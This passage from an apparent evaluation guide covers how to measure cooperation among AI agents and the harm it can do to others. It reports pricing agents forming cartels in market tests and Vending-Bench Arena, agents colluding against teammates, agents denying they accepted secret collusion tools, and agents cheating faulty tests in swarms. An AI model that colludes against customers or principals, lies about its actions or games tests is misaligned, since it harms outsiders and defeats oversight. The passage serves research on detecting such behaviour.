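| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

These are large differences between mechanisms that can all sustain cooperation in theory. More information about partners made reputation less effective, perhaps because the models handle long histories badly. Contracts rank above mediation mostly because of the public goods game. GPT-4o and the Qwen model often failed to delegate to the mediator even when its design was sound, whereas players nearly always accepted the winning contract. Mediation does slightly better than contracts in the trust game, so the order of the top two doesn't hold in general.

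The columns measure different things. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, every cooperative choice adds the same amount, so the score equals the cooperation rate. In the trust game, the score equals the investor's cooperation rate alone. The 0.78 for contracts means the investor put money in in 84 of 108 games, compared with 87 under mediation and 10 with no mechanism. If the customers in the traveler's dilemma lost whatever the sellers gained, every score in that column would be 0. The average would then fall from 0.80 to 0.62 for contracts and from 0.70 to 0.53 for mediation, but the ranking would stay the same.

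The average payoff can also hide that one player ended up much worse off, because contract payments cancel out across the group. In the public goods game with contracts, the models averaged 1.44 points, close to the 1.5 from full cooperation. Claude averaged only 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had free-ridden, while the Qwen model averaged 1.78. Claude's figure has a margin of error of 0.62, so a few lopsided contracts may account for it. The paper says that Claude could be "overly nice" under contracts.

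Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more. The simulation started with equal shares of each model and ran for 1,000 steps. The average payoff rose to 0.99 under repetition and to 1.00 under both mediation and contracts. Without a mechanism it fell to 0.02, because the simulated users abandoned GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated regularly.

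So these mechanisms give each agent a self-interested reason to cooperate, and the models mostly seem to act on it. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify the models' written reasoning, the most common justifications were the agent's own payoff and equilibrium play. This is an advantage if the aim is cooperation that doesn't depend on goodwill. It also means that nothing in the set-up would stop the agents from cooperating at someone else's expense. In the paper's impact statement, the researchers warn that agents may cooperate with each other while disregarding everyone else, for example by colluding, and recommend using the research with caution.

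### Do models notice when contributing is wasteful?

The most direct test would be to set the multiplier m below 1, so that the pool shrinks, and see whether an agent stops giving. A model that contributes just as much as it does when the pool grows is responding to the word "contribute" or to a habit rather than to the benefit.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) comes close to this test. One of its three games is a public goods game between a language model and a scripted partner whose rule appears in the prompt. Each player gets 10 tokens a round for up to five rounds. A contributed token returns between 0.525 and 0.975 to the giver and an amount in the same range to the partner. The giver therefore loses part of each contributed token, but the contribution raises joint earnings before any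 adjustment.

The researchers changed this in two ways. First, they gave contributions an effect on the environment. The prompt states this effect in numbers, but it isn't counted in either player's earnings. Contributing harms the environment in three out of eight settings, helps it in three and has no effect in two. Second, they varied how much each player's earnings were worth. In some settings, the model's earnings are multiplied by 4/3 and the partner's by 2/3, so a token the model keeps is worth 1.33. If the model contributes that token and each player gets 0.525 back, the result is worth 0.70 to the model and 0.35 to the partner, or 1.05 in total. This is equivalent to an m of about 0.79, almost the same as the shrinking pool in the first table. The model's own contributions reduce total value in this way in only about one setting in thirteen.

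The paper doesn't report separate contribution rates for the wasteful or harmful settings. It pools them with the others to estimate what each model cares about. Apart from a constant factor, its formula for how much a model values an outcome is

M[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE.

X is the model's earnings, Y is the partner's earnings, and E is the effect on the environment. M, q and e are the weights on money, inequality and the environment, and their sizes add up to 1. The altruism share, a, runs from 0 for a model that cares only about its own earnings to 1 for one that cares only about the partner's. The researchers fitted these values to the models' choices while allowing for mistakes, short-sighted planning and a tendency to repeat the last move.

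Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, three open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters each, gave roughly equal weight to their own and the other person's earnings in simple choice tasks taken from behavioural economics. In the games, with no instructions about what to value, altruism was close to zero for all three. In the public goods game, Muse and Qwen also gave close to zero weight to the environment, while Gemma gave it somewhat more.

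A model like this will mostly keep its tokens whether contributing does harm or good. Keeping them is right when contributing does harm, but the model's low cooperation rate in those settings is no evidence that it noticed the harm.

Better evidence comes from runs in which the prompt told the models what to care about. When it told them to care only about the environment, the estimated weight they placed on the environment in the public goods game averaged 0.88 out of 1. Contributing helped the environment in some settings and harmed it in others, so a model that always or never contributed should not have produced such a high estimate. These models can evidently take a stated harm into account when they are told to care about it. But the same instruction produced a weight of only 0.42 in a game about harvesting a shared resource.

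These findings cover only harms that the prompt spells out. Abels and colleagues told the models the exact rule linking each choice to the environment, and they used one wording for each game. A deployed agent would often have to find out for itself that its contributions were hurting somebody, which is harder.

A model may also cooperate for reasons that have nothing to do with the benefits. In CoopEval's games without a mechanism, GPT-4o chose the cooperative action about half the time in every game except the public goods game, where it free-rode about 80% of the time. In some of its written reasoning, it correctly identified the dominant action but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". When the random choice happened to be cooperative, it still counted toward GPT-4o's cooperation rate.

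### People who contribute when nobody gains

Researchers disagree about how much human cooperation has a similar explanation. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation...*, tested 616 people at a Swiss university using the running example's values: groups of four, 20 units each and a multiplier of 1.6. Before playing with one another, participants played one round with three computers that chose at random. The instructions made clear that no other participant would gain or lose. A contributed unit therefore returned 0.4 to the giver and benefited nobody else, like a public goods game with an m of 0.4.

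Even so, 82% of the participants contributed, and the average contribution was 41% of the endowment, or 8.2 units. At a loss of 0.6 per unit, the average participant lost about 5 of their 20 units. When they moved on to groups of real people, they started by contributing about 47%, not much more than they had given to the machines.

The researchers then varied what people saw after each of nine rounds. Contributions fell from 47% to 29% among people who saw only their groupmates' contributions, and from 49% to 18% among those who saw only their own earnings. People who saw both also cut their contributions faster than those who saw only contributions. Anyone who understands the rules can calculate their earnings from the contributions, so seeing the earnings should have made no difference. Burton-Chellew and Guérin conclude that most participants were trying to make money and had to learn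 that contributing was a bad way to do it.

Answers to a question at the end support this. Only 25% of participants correctly answered no when asked whether a player who wants to maximise earnings in a single round should take the others' contributions into account. But confusion on this point can't be the whole explanation, because 105 of the 153 people who answered correctly had given something to the computers. They may have learned the answer during the game, or some people may give out of habit when a task looks like a request for contributions.

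If people often contribute without working out the benefits, changing the benefits might not affect their contributions much. Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024), in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, found little effect when people decide only once. They doubled the return on each contributed token from 0.4 to 0.8 per member of a four-person group, which raised m from 1.6 to 3.2. Average contributions stayed between 40% and 50% of the endowment. With the endowment unchanged, contributions fell by 0.7 percentage points, well within the margin of error. The main comparison covered 716 people in Britain and Austria, enough to detect a difference of about 8 points.

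The cooperation rates were therefore almost the same, but each token added 0.6 to the group's total at the lower return and 2.2 at the higher one. An evaluator who looked only at the rates would have missed this nearly fourfold difference in the value created.

A companion experiment added four outsiders, who shared the benefits of a four-person group's contributions but could not contribute themselves. In the version where the outsiders had no decision to make, each token brought 1.6 to the contributors' group and another 1.6 to the outsiders at the low return. The high return doubled both amounts. Because the outsiders gain, h is negative in the formula from the start of this section, and the value created per token rises from 2.2 to 5.4. Contributions rose by 1.6 percentage points, again well within the margin of error.

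Struwe and colleagues don't think confusion explains their results. Participants had to answer comprehension questions correctly before they could continue, only 2.8% said afterwards that they had not fully understood the task, and excluding those people did not change the results. The contributions were also not random, since people gave more when they expected others to, and those who said they wanted to increase social welfare gave about 24 percentage points more than those who did not.

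Some of these arguments are weaker than they look. People who misunderstand a game usually don't know it. In the Swiss experiment, only 3% chose "do not know" on the question about maximising earnings, while 72% gave a wrong answer. The link between expectations and contributions also fits both accounts, because people who wrongly believe that the most profitable choice depends on what others do will match others' contributions too. The link with social welfare is harder to explain as a mistake. It suggests that a good number of people want to help but pay little attention to how much help each token provides.

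The insensitivity may also be limited to single decisions. Struwe and colleagues cite many experiments with repeated rounds in which people give more when the return is higher, by 17 to 30 percentage points already in the first round. They explain this by noting that a contribution in a repeated game can encourage others to contribute later, which makes a higher return worth pursuing. A single decision has no later rounds to influence, and their participants didn't expect others to give more at the higher return.

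These findings affect how evaluators should compare AI agents with people. In the reviews that Affonso cites, people contributed an average of 37.7% of their endowment in public goods games, slightly less than the Swiss participants gave to computers. The reviews cover many different games, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Even so, a model that contributes less than people do may be less willing to help, or it may understand the payoffs better. To distinguish these explanations, an evaluator has to see what the model does when its contributions help nobody.

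## Check for harm to customers when agents set prices

Sellers cooperate by keeping prices high, as in CoopEval's traveler's dilemma, and defect by undercutting each other. Sellers who coordinate on a high price are a cartel, and if none of them defects, their cooperation rate is 100%. The cartel harms its customers, who are outsiders, but this harm is easy to calculate from prices and sales, unlike many harms to outsiders.

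### A cartel in numbers

Suppose customers buy 100 − P units of a drink when the price is P, and each unit costs the sellers 10. Buyers' surplus is the most that buyers would have paid for what they bought, minus what they paid, which here equals (100 − P)²/2. The sellers' joint profit is (P − 10)(100 − P), which is highest at a price of 55.

| Price | Units sold | Buyers' surplus | Sellers' profit | Total | Lost surplus |
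|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (equal to cost) | 90 | 4,050 | 0 | 4,050 | 0 |
| 40 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 3,600 | 450 |
| 55 (cartel) | 45 | 1,012.5 | 2,025 | 3,037.5 | 1,012.5 |

Raising the price from 10 to the cartel price costs buyers 3,037.5. Sellers get 2,025 of this. The other 1,012.5 is deadweight loss, which is surplus that nobody gets because 45 units go unsold even though customers valued them at more than they cost to make.

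The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two sellers offer identical drinks and can each charge 55 or 40. Customers buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are the same. Each seller earns 1,012.5 if both charge 55 and 900 if both charge 40. If only one charges 40, that seller earns 1,800 and the other earns nothing. Charging 40 is therefore the dominant action, though both earn more if both charge 55.

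| Sellers charging 55 | Cooperation rate | Sellers' joint profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1,800 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| 1 | 50% | 1,800 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 100% | 2,025 | 1,012.5 | 3,037.5 |

When the sellers cooperate fully, they gain 225 and the buyers lose 787.5, which is 3.5 times as much. An evaluator who recorded only the cooperation rate and the sellers' payoffs would see both go up.

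### When the total stays the same

Adding the buyers' surplus to the sellers' profit reveals the harm in this market because a higher price reduces sales. The same sum would not reveal it in the main market used to test pricing agents in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026). Customers there buy 1,000 units every round at any price up to 0.36, and each unit costs the sellers 0.10, so the total is always 1,000 × (0.36 − 0.10) = 260. Raising the price from 0.10 to 0.36 moves all of that from the buyers to the sellers.

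Total welfare is the same at both prices, so a score based on it doesn't show the transfer from customers to sellers. Evaluators need to report buyers' surplus separately to judge whether that transfer is a harm, which depends on how much weight they give to customers compared with sellers.

### From trial and error to language models

Researchers worried about pricing algorithms before language models could set prices. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that two Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error which action brings the highest reward in each situation, could end up setting prices above the competitive level without being told to. These programs need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether firms would ever use them.

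Language models need no training for the task. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two pricing agents in the same kind of market. They prompted each agent to maximise its long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, retaliation or price wars. The agents saw each other's past prices but couldn't send messages, and they soon charged well above the competitive price. The researchers later found the same with GPT-5.2.

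Small changes to the prompt had large effects. One version included a statement that a seller who charges less than a competitor will usually sell more. In another, the instruction to think of long-run profit was repeated, and the two sellers earned close to monopoly profit. To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset some runs to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with notes about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more.

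Not every model raises prices as much. Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, using 21 runs of 300 rounds for each prompt. Under the profit-focused prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% of runs ended above the monopoly price. Under the other prompt, the average price was slightly below the competitive price.

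### The same model under two deployments

The study by Bichler and colleagues shows how much the result can depend on the software around the model. Most of its agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash. In one deployment, the agent saw the full price history, including its rival's prices, and set a new price every round. In the other, it saw only a summary of its own results and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 or 50 rounds.

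| Sellers | Runs | Average price | Buyers' share of the 260 | Sellers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents with summaries | 10 for each interval | 0.113 | 95% | 5% |
| One agent with summaries, one standard learning algorithm | 10 for each of four algorithms | 0.142 to 0.173 | 72% to 84% | 16% to 28% |
| Two agents with full histories | 5 | 0.322 | 15% | 85% |

The prompt doesn't explain the gap between the first and last rows. Customers of the agents that set prices for 50 rounds at a time still kept 95%, even though those agents had the same profit-first instructions as the agents with full histories.

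A seller's profit is a poor measure of harm to customers, because a high profit can come from overcharging them or from offering them a better deal than competitors do. In the markets in the middle row, the language model took 72% to 74% of the profit, mostly by undercutting algorithms that were slow to lower their prices.

The researchers changed the features one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They did this in a second market, where the two products differ slightly and a more expensive seller loses only some of its customers, so even competing sellers charge more than cost. The competitive benchmark is the Nash equilibrium price for a single round, which is 1.47 with a cost of 1.

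| Set-up | Average price | Buyers' surplus | Sellers' profit | Lost surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 71.5 | 44.6 | 0% |
| Full history, rival's price visible | 1.91 | 33.7 | 67.4 | 12.9% |
| Full history, rival's price hidden | 1.73 | 49.6 | 59.4 | 6.1% |
| Summary, rival's price visible | 1.71 | 50.7 | 59.4 | 5.1% |
| Summary, rival's price hidden | 1.61 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 2.5% |
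| As above, with a mix of prices for 50 rounds | 1.53 | 66.1 | 49.0 | 0.8% |

In the second row, buyers lost 53% of their surplus, but the total is only 12.9% below the benchmark because sellers gained most of what buyers lost. Each set-up had only five runs, and some varied widely, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the exact figures. Hiding a rival's price doesn't always help customers, because when one agent keeps its price high, another can discover from its own sales that high prices work.

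### How many sellers, and how different

Textbook economics predicts that cartels are harder to sustain with more sellers. Keppo, Li and colleagues tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2025), using a small open-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 in a market with the same demand formula. They told the agents to value future profits and ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds.

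They report prices 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. All four figures use $1.47 as the competitive price, which is correct only for two sellers. By the paper's own demand formula, the competitive price falls as sellers join:

| Sellers | Average price | Reported elevation | Competitive price for this number of sellers | Elevation above that price |
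|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Prices fall once there are more than three sellers, so the main finding holds. But five sellers still charge about 15% too much, and the true figure may be higher because $1.51 is the average of only the lowest price on offer in the final round. Customers do worst with three sellers, who charge $2.00, exactly the price that maximises their joint profit.

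More sellers don't guarantee lower prices. In single runs by Bichler and colleagues, buyers kept 38% of the surplus with three full-history agents and none with four. The four agents all charged the maximum price from round 74 onwards.

Differences between sellers also affect prices. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learning program, the two never settled on a stable price and ended 2% above the competitive level, or 8% if the program kept learning. The figure was 10% when one agent took future profit into account and the other only immediate profit, and 7% when one of two agents was not shown its rival's prices. But two models of different sizes still charged 21% above the competitive level, with the larger one setting a price that the smaller one learned to follow.

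Mixing algorithms does not always protect customers. Bichler and colleagues paired a full-history agent with a simple rule that raised its price one step after each sale and lowered it one step after each round without a sale. From round 3, the agent matched the rule's price. Each tie gave both sales, so the rule raised its price again. By round 21, both had reached the maximum price, and they stayed there.

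Adding a competitor can also lower high prices. Garra compared three remedies: a warning in the prompt, a payoff reduced by expected damages for overcharging, and an extra seller that set prices at random. The warning lowered prices but often left them above the competitive level, while damages brought them close to that level. The extra seller had the largest effect, pushing prices below a benchmark that Garra had recalculated to account for the added seller.

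Evidence is mixed on whether telling agents not to collude is enough. In the tests by Keppo and colleagues, this instruction cut the average price set by two GPT-5-mini agents from $2.31 to $1.04, just above the cost of $1. But in *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found no reliable improvement from a written ban in markets where two firms decide how much of several goods to produce. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6% only when a separate system monitored the market and imposed penalties. These firms colluded by dividing the goods between them, so a test that checked only for matching prices could miss the collusion.

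### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs tests AI agents by having them run businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is the money in its bank account at the end. The Arena version puts competing machines at the same location and lets the agents email one another. Because the score counts only the seller's money, agents can raise it by forming a cartel and overcharging customers.

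Several of Anthropic's models have formed cartels there. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed one, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in them, though less than earlier models. Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in its Arena test, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

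In a July 2026 test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were all paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14, according to TechCrunch, as quoted in Reece (2026).

A cooperation rate would record a betrayal, but customers saved one cent on a drink that was still priced 43% above what the sellers had paid. In a similar run by Bichler and colleagues, a full-history agent charged the maximum price in each of the last 100 rounds, while its rival charged the maximum in two-thirds of them and one step less in the rest. If any price below the maximum counts as defection, the pair's cooperation rate was about 83%, and buyers kept 2% of the surplus.

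Agents can treat customers badly without colluding on prices. The newest study, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), reports no collusion by any of the three models, but Opus 5.5 refused customers refunds and Grok 4.7 refused most of the refunds they asked for. The lack of collusion is still an improvement on Opus 5, which had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, although it faced different competitors, which may account for some of the change.

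### Matching prices without an agreement

Collusion is easy to recognise when the agents write it down. In a pricing experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3, and one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

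Anthropic calls both cases collusion. Both would also fit a definition that Fish and colleagues adopt, which covers any above-competitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word because of its legal implications. Someone who thinks collusion requires an agreement would count only the case with the private channel.

Matching prices alone are weak evidence of harm to customers. Sellers who compete until prices fall to cost also charge identical prices, and agents that run on the same model may reach the same price independently. Anthropic doesn't report how far the matched prices were above the wholesale cost, so the match doesn't establish that customers paid too much. Keppo and colleagues look for both a stable common price and one above the competitive level.

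Reading the agents' reasoning helps an evaluator, as the experiment with price-war notes showed, but it may not settle the matter, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives its choices. Some algorithms also produce no reasoning to read. Bichler and colleagues tested one, a standard learning algorithm called UCB, which tracks its own profits and favours prices it has tried less often. Two copies stayed close to the maximum price, though neither used any information about the other's prices.

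Customers pay the same whether a high price comes from an agreement, a learned habit or an accident. Keppo and colleagues therefore argue for measuring outcomes. They note that enforcement against people who collude without an explicit agreement also targets their conduct rather than their thoughts. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, as saying, "'The model did it' is not compliance." A company is still responsible for what its software does, even if the software is opaque.

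The drawback is that an outcome doesn't show its cause, and a high price may be a mistake. Without the instruction to avoid collusion, the two GPT-5-mini agents charged $2.31, well above the $1.92 that would have maximised their joint profit. The market's demand formula implies that, compared with the competitive price, $2.31 raises the sellers' profit by only about 7% but cuts buyers' surplus by about 84%, so an evaluator who looked only at profits would have seen little sign of the harm.

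Control runs can help distinguish coordination from bad pricing. Keppo and colleagues first checked that their DeepSeek agent could find the best price when it had no competitors. They then told two agents to consider only immediate profit, and the price settled at the competitive level of $1.47. The same model charged $1.80 when it had a reason to consider future rounds, so an inability to compete probably didn't cause the higher price.

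### What to record in a market test

- Record the price that customers pay in every round and compare it with the competitive benchmark for that market and number of sellers. An average can hide whether prices were steady or rose and fell as sellers undercut one another.
- Report buyers' surplus in money and as a share of what buyers would have at the benchmark. If the simulation includes refunds or faulty goods, subtract what customers lose through them.
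- Report lost surplus separately from the money that moves from buyers to sellers. If demand is fixed, lost surplus will be zero at any price up to the most that customers would pay.
- Vary the number of sellers and allow a new one to enter after prices have settled. Recalculate the benchmark each time.
- List each seller's model or algorithm, instructions and access to rivals' prices, and repeat the test with different combinations. A result from copies of one agent may not hold in a mixed market.

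## Check for coalitions that work against the rest of the system

A cartel of sellers harms customers, who are outside the group. A coalition of agents can also harm its own teammates or its principals, the people and organisations on whose behalf the agents act. Two agents that share information, keep their promises and never interfere with each other look highly cooperative, even when they harm the rest of the system. To detect that harm, an evaluator needs a definition of collusion that takes other parties' losses into account.

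### Two definitions of collusion

Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, define collusion by comparing payoffs. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, apply the definition to language models. It works in four steps:

1. Choose two patterns of behaviour for the whole group: a baseline and the one under suspicion.
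2. Name at least two colluders and at least one victim. No agent can be both.
3. Check that every colluder's expected payoff is higher than in the baseline.
4. Check that every victim's expected payoff is lower than in the baseline.

Behaviour that passes both checks is weakly collusive. It is strongly collusive if both patterns are also Nash equilibria. Zeng and Rudzicz test only for the weak form because language models don't necessarily play equilibria. Neither form depends on the agents' intentions. Both definitions count only players as victims, so an evaluator concerned about customers or the public has to add them to the game with their own payoffs.

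Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, start from a team with a shared goal. Let F measure how well the team does by that goal. A coalition of two or more agents colludes if

F(reference) − F(actual) ≥ Δ.

The actual outcome is what happens when the coalition makes its choices and everyone else behaves as in a baseline. The reference is the best possible outcome or, if nobody can calculate that, what the team achieves in normal operation. The left-hand side is the team's regret, the gap between the reference outcome and the actual one. The evaluator sets the threshold Δ. This definition doesn't require the coalition to gain anything.

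### A task-allocation example

Suppose four agents work for the same company and each takes one of five tasks. This is a simplified version of a ticket-assignment problem in *COLOSSEUM*. The table shows how many points each agent would earn on each task, given its skills. If two agents take the same task, the second earns nothing.

| Agent | Login | Payments | Search | Uploads | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
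| A | 8 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 2 |

The best assignment gives login to A, search to B, payments to C and uploads to D, for a total of 35. But A would earn one more point on payments, and B would earn one more on uploads. Suppose A and B form a coalition.

Nakamura and colleagues also calculate each agent's regret, which is the most it could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus what it did earn. The coalition advantage is the non-members' average regret minus the members' average regret.

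| What happens | A | B | C | D | Total | Team regret | Members' average regret | Non-members' average regret | Coalition advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best assignment | 8 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A takes payments and B takes uploads | 9 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 26 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| They also tell C that login is taken | 9 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 23 | 12 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A and B do nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 7.5 | 0 | −7.5 |

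In the second row, A and B gain a point each, C loses 5 and D loses 6. This is weak collusion by the payoff-based definition, and collusion by *COLOSSEUM*'s definition at any threshold up to 9. Yet the coalition advantage is zero, because C and D have no regret: they choose the best options left after A and B have taken payments and uploads. The advantage becomes positive only when C believes the lie and overlooks a better task. An evaluator who relied on this measure would detect the deception but would not detect A and B taking payments and uploads, which causes most of the harm.

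The two definitions disagree about the last row. By *COLOSSEUM*'s definition it is collusion, because the team loses 15 points when A and B stop working. By the payoff-based definition it isn't, because A and B lose and nobody else's payoff changes. A coalition that took points from its teammates without changing the total would be collusion by the payoff-based definition but not by *COLOSSEUM*'s. Some pairs in *COLOSSEUM*'s hospital simulation came close to this. When a pair included the agent that controlled supplies and was instructed to favour itself discreetly, it usually gained an advantage, while the hospital's overall regret stayed about the same as with honest agents.

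Neither definition requires an agreement. If A and B never exchange a message and each picks its own best-paid task, the result still matches the second row. The payoffs show that C and D lost out, but only the agents' messages or reasoning can show whether A and B planned it.

### Agents that plan to collude and don't

To see whether models form coalitions without being asked, Nakamura and colleagues ran teams of agents on each of nineteen models. The agents discussed who should do what, then each made its choice. In one condition, two randomly chosen members also had a private channel, which was introduced as neutrally as the public one. In another, the researchers also told the pair to maximise its own joint reward. A language model judge rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. The table compares both conditions with teams that had only a public channel.

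| Change from public channel only | Private channel | Private channel and instruction to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The evidence that most models tend to collude when they have a secret channel is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. "Most" here means eleven out of nineteen, which is about what one would expect if the channel did nothing and each model's advantage moved up or down by chance. The average advantage rose by 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. The judge's rating did rise reliably, by 0.51 points, and in an appendix the researchers describe the unprompted collusion as mainly a matter of communication.

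Even the private messages may be ordinary, helpful coordination. In the paper's example of an unprompted one, an agent claims a high-priority task that suits its skills and suggests that the two agents avoid duplicating work. The best evidence of a change in behaviour comes from GPT-4.1-mini, whose coalition advantage rose by 2.18 in 50 paired runs, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. But the researchers chose this model for the larger test because its advantage had already risen a lot in the smaller one.

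Messages and actions can point in different directions, and Nakamura and colleagues name the combinations:

| | Actions favour the coalition | Actions don't favour the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| **Messages show a plan** | Direct collusion | Attempted collusion, or "collusion on paper" |
| **Messages show no plan** | Hidden collusion | No sign of collusion |

Kimi K2 agents instructed to collude talked about doing so but gained little, even when the researchers let them choose tasks first. They didn't take the better tasks that were available. An evaluator who scored only actions would pass these agents, although a more capable model with the same inclination might succeed. An evaluator who scored only messages would report harm that never happened and miss any coalition that coordinates without discussing it.

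Neither score could substitute for the other. Across the nineteen models, the changes in coalition advantage and in the judge's rating had a correlation of −0.24 without the instruction to favour the pair and −0.14 with it, neither distinguishable from zero. A model's messages were therefore little help in predicting what it would do.

The judge is a source of error. Its ranking of 36 transcripts agreed fairly well with the ranking by three human annotators on whether collusion had occurred (0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less well on questions about tampering and manipulation (0.37 and 0.42). The annotators also disagreed more with one another on those questions, so a better judge wouldn't remove the whole problem.

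Asking the agents afterwards can't replace either kind of evidence. Zeng and Rudzicz asked newer models that had accepted a secret tool whether they had done so. In 72 of 456 cases, the model denied it. Nearly all the denials came when the questioner could see only the model's answer, not the record. Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time in that condition, and often denied accepting permitted tools too, while Claude Opus 5 never did. In 65 of the 72 denials, the model also kept the tool.

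### Who gains from an alliance

Those tools came from an experiment that tests separately whether a model will accept the means to collude and what happens once it has them. Zeng and Rudzicz offered agents either a private channel to one other player or a secret hint that both allies would receive. The alliance formed only if the partner also agreed. Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, although the offer described them as secret and unfair to the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused that offer, but they accepted between 49% and 100% of the time when a neutral description left out the unfairness.

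Four newer models show a similar pattern. These are their acceptance rates when the prompt didn't mention an observer:

| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Hint, described as unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hint, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

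A test that offers only tools labelled unfair would therefore make several of these models look safer than they are, since a real attacker has no reason to include the label. Zeng and Rudzicz treat refusal as the right answer throughout, but accepting a private channel harms nobody by itself, and a model that reads a neutral offer may reasonably think the tool is part of the game.

The harm appears during play, which the researchers studied only with four small, older models. In Liar's Bar, four players lay cards face down and say what the cards are. Only the next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge risks elimination. When allies had a private channel, about three-quarters of their messages contained promises not to challenge each other, and their challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%.

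| Average points per game | No tool | Private channel |
|---|---|---|
| Each ally | 10.33 | 31.80 |
| Each other player | 3.89 | 3.06 |
| All four players | 28.4 | 69.7 |

The group's total more than doubled, because the game doesn't have a fixed number of points to share out. An evaluator who treated total points as the team's goal would record a large improvement and no collusion. The payoff-based definition counts this as collusion, but only because each of the other players lost 0.83 points per game. That is a small drop for a study with three random seeds per condition, and the future allies were already far ahead without a tool. The increase in inequality is much clearer than the harm to the other players.

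In the second game, Cleanup, players earn points by collecting apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river. Cleaning earns the cleaner no points, so a cooperation rate would count it as cooperation. After the alliance formed, the other two players almost stopped cleaning and their scores levelled off. Players can freeze each other for five steps, and presumably the allies kept doing this to the others. The victims would then have low cooperation rates if each agent were measured separately.

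### Cheating that spreads and collusion that lasts

Agents can also collectively undermine their principal without forming an alliance. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. It could report the fault, submit correct code and fail, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code to get past the test.

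When they worked alone, 7% of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, agents could read a file that showed their teammates' earlier code and whether the system had accepted it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats reduced the cheating but did not stop it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 (34%) still cheated.

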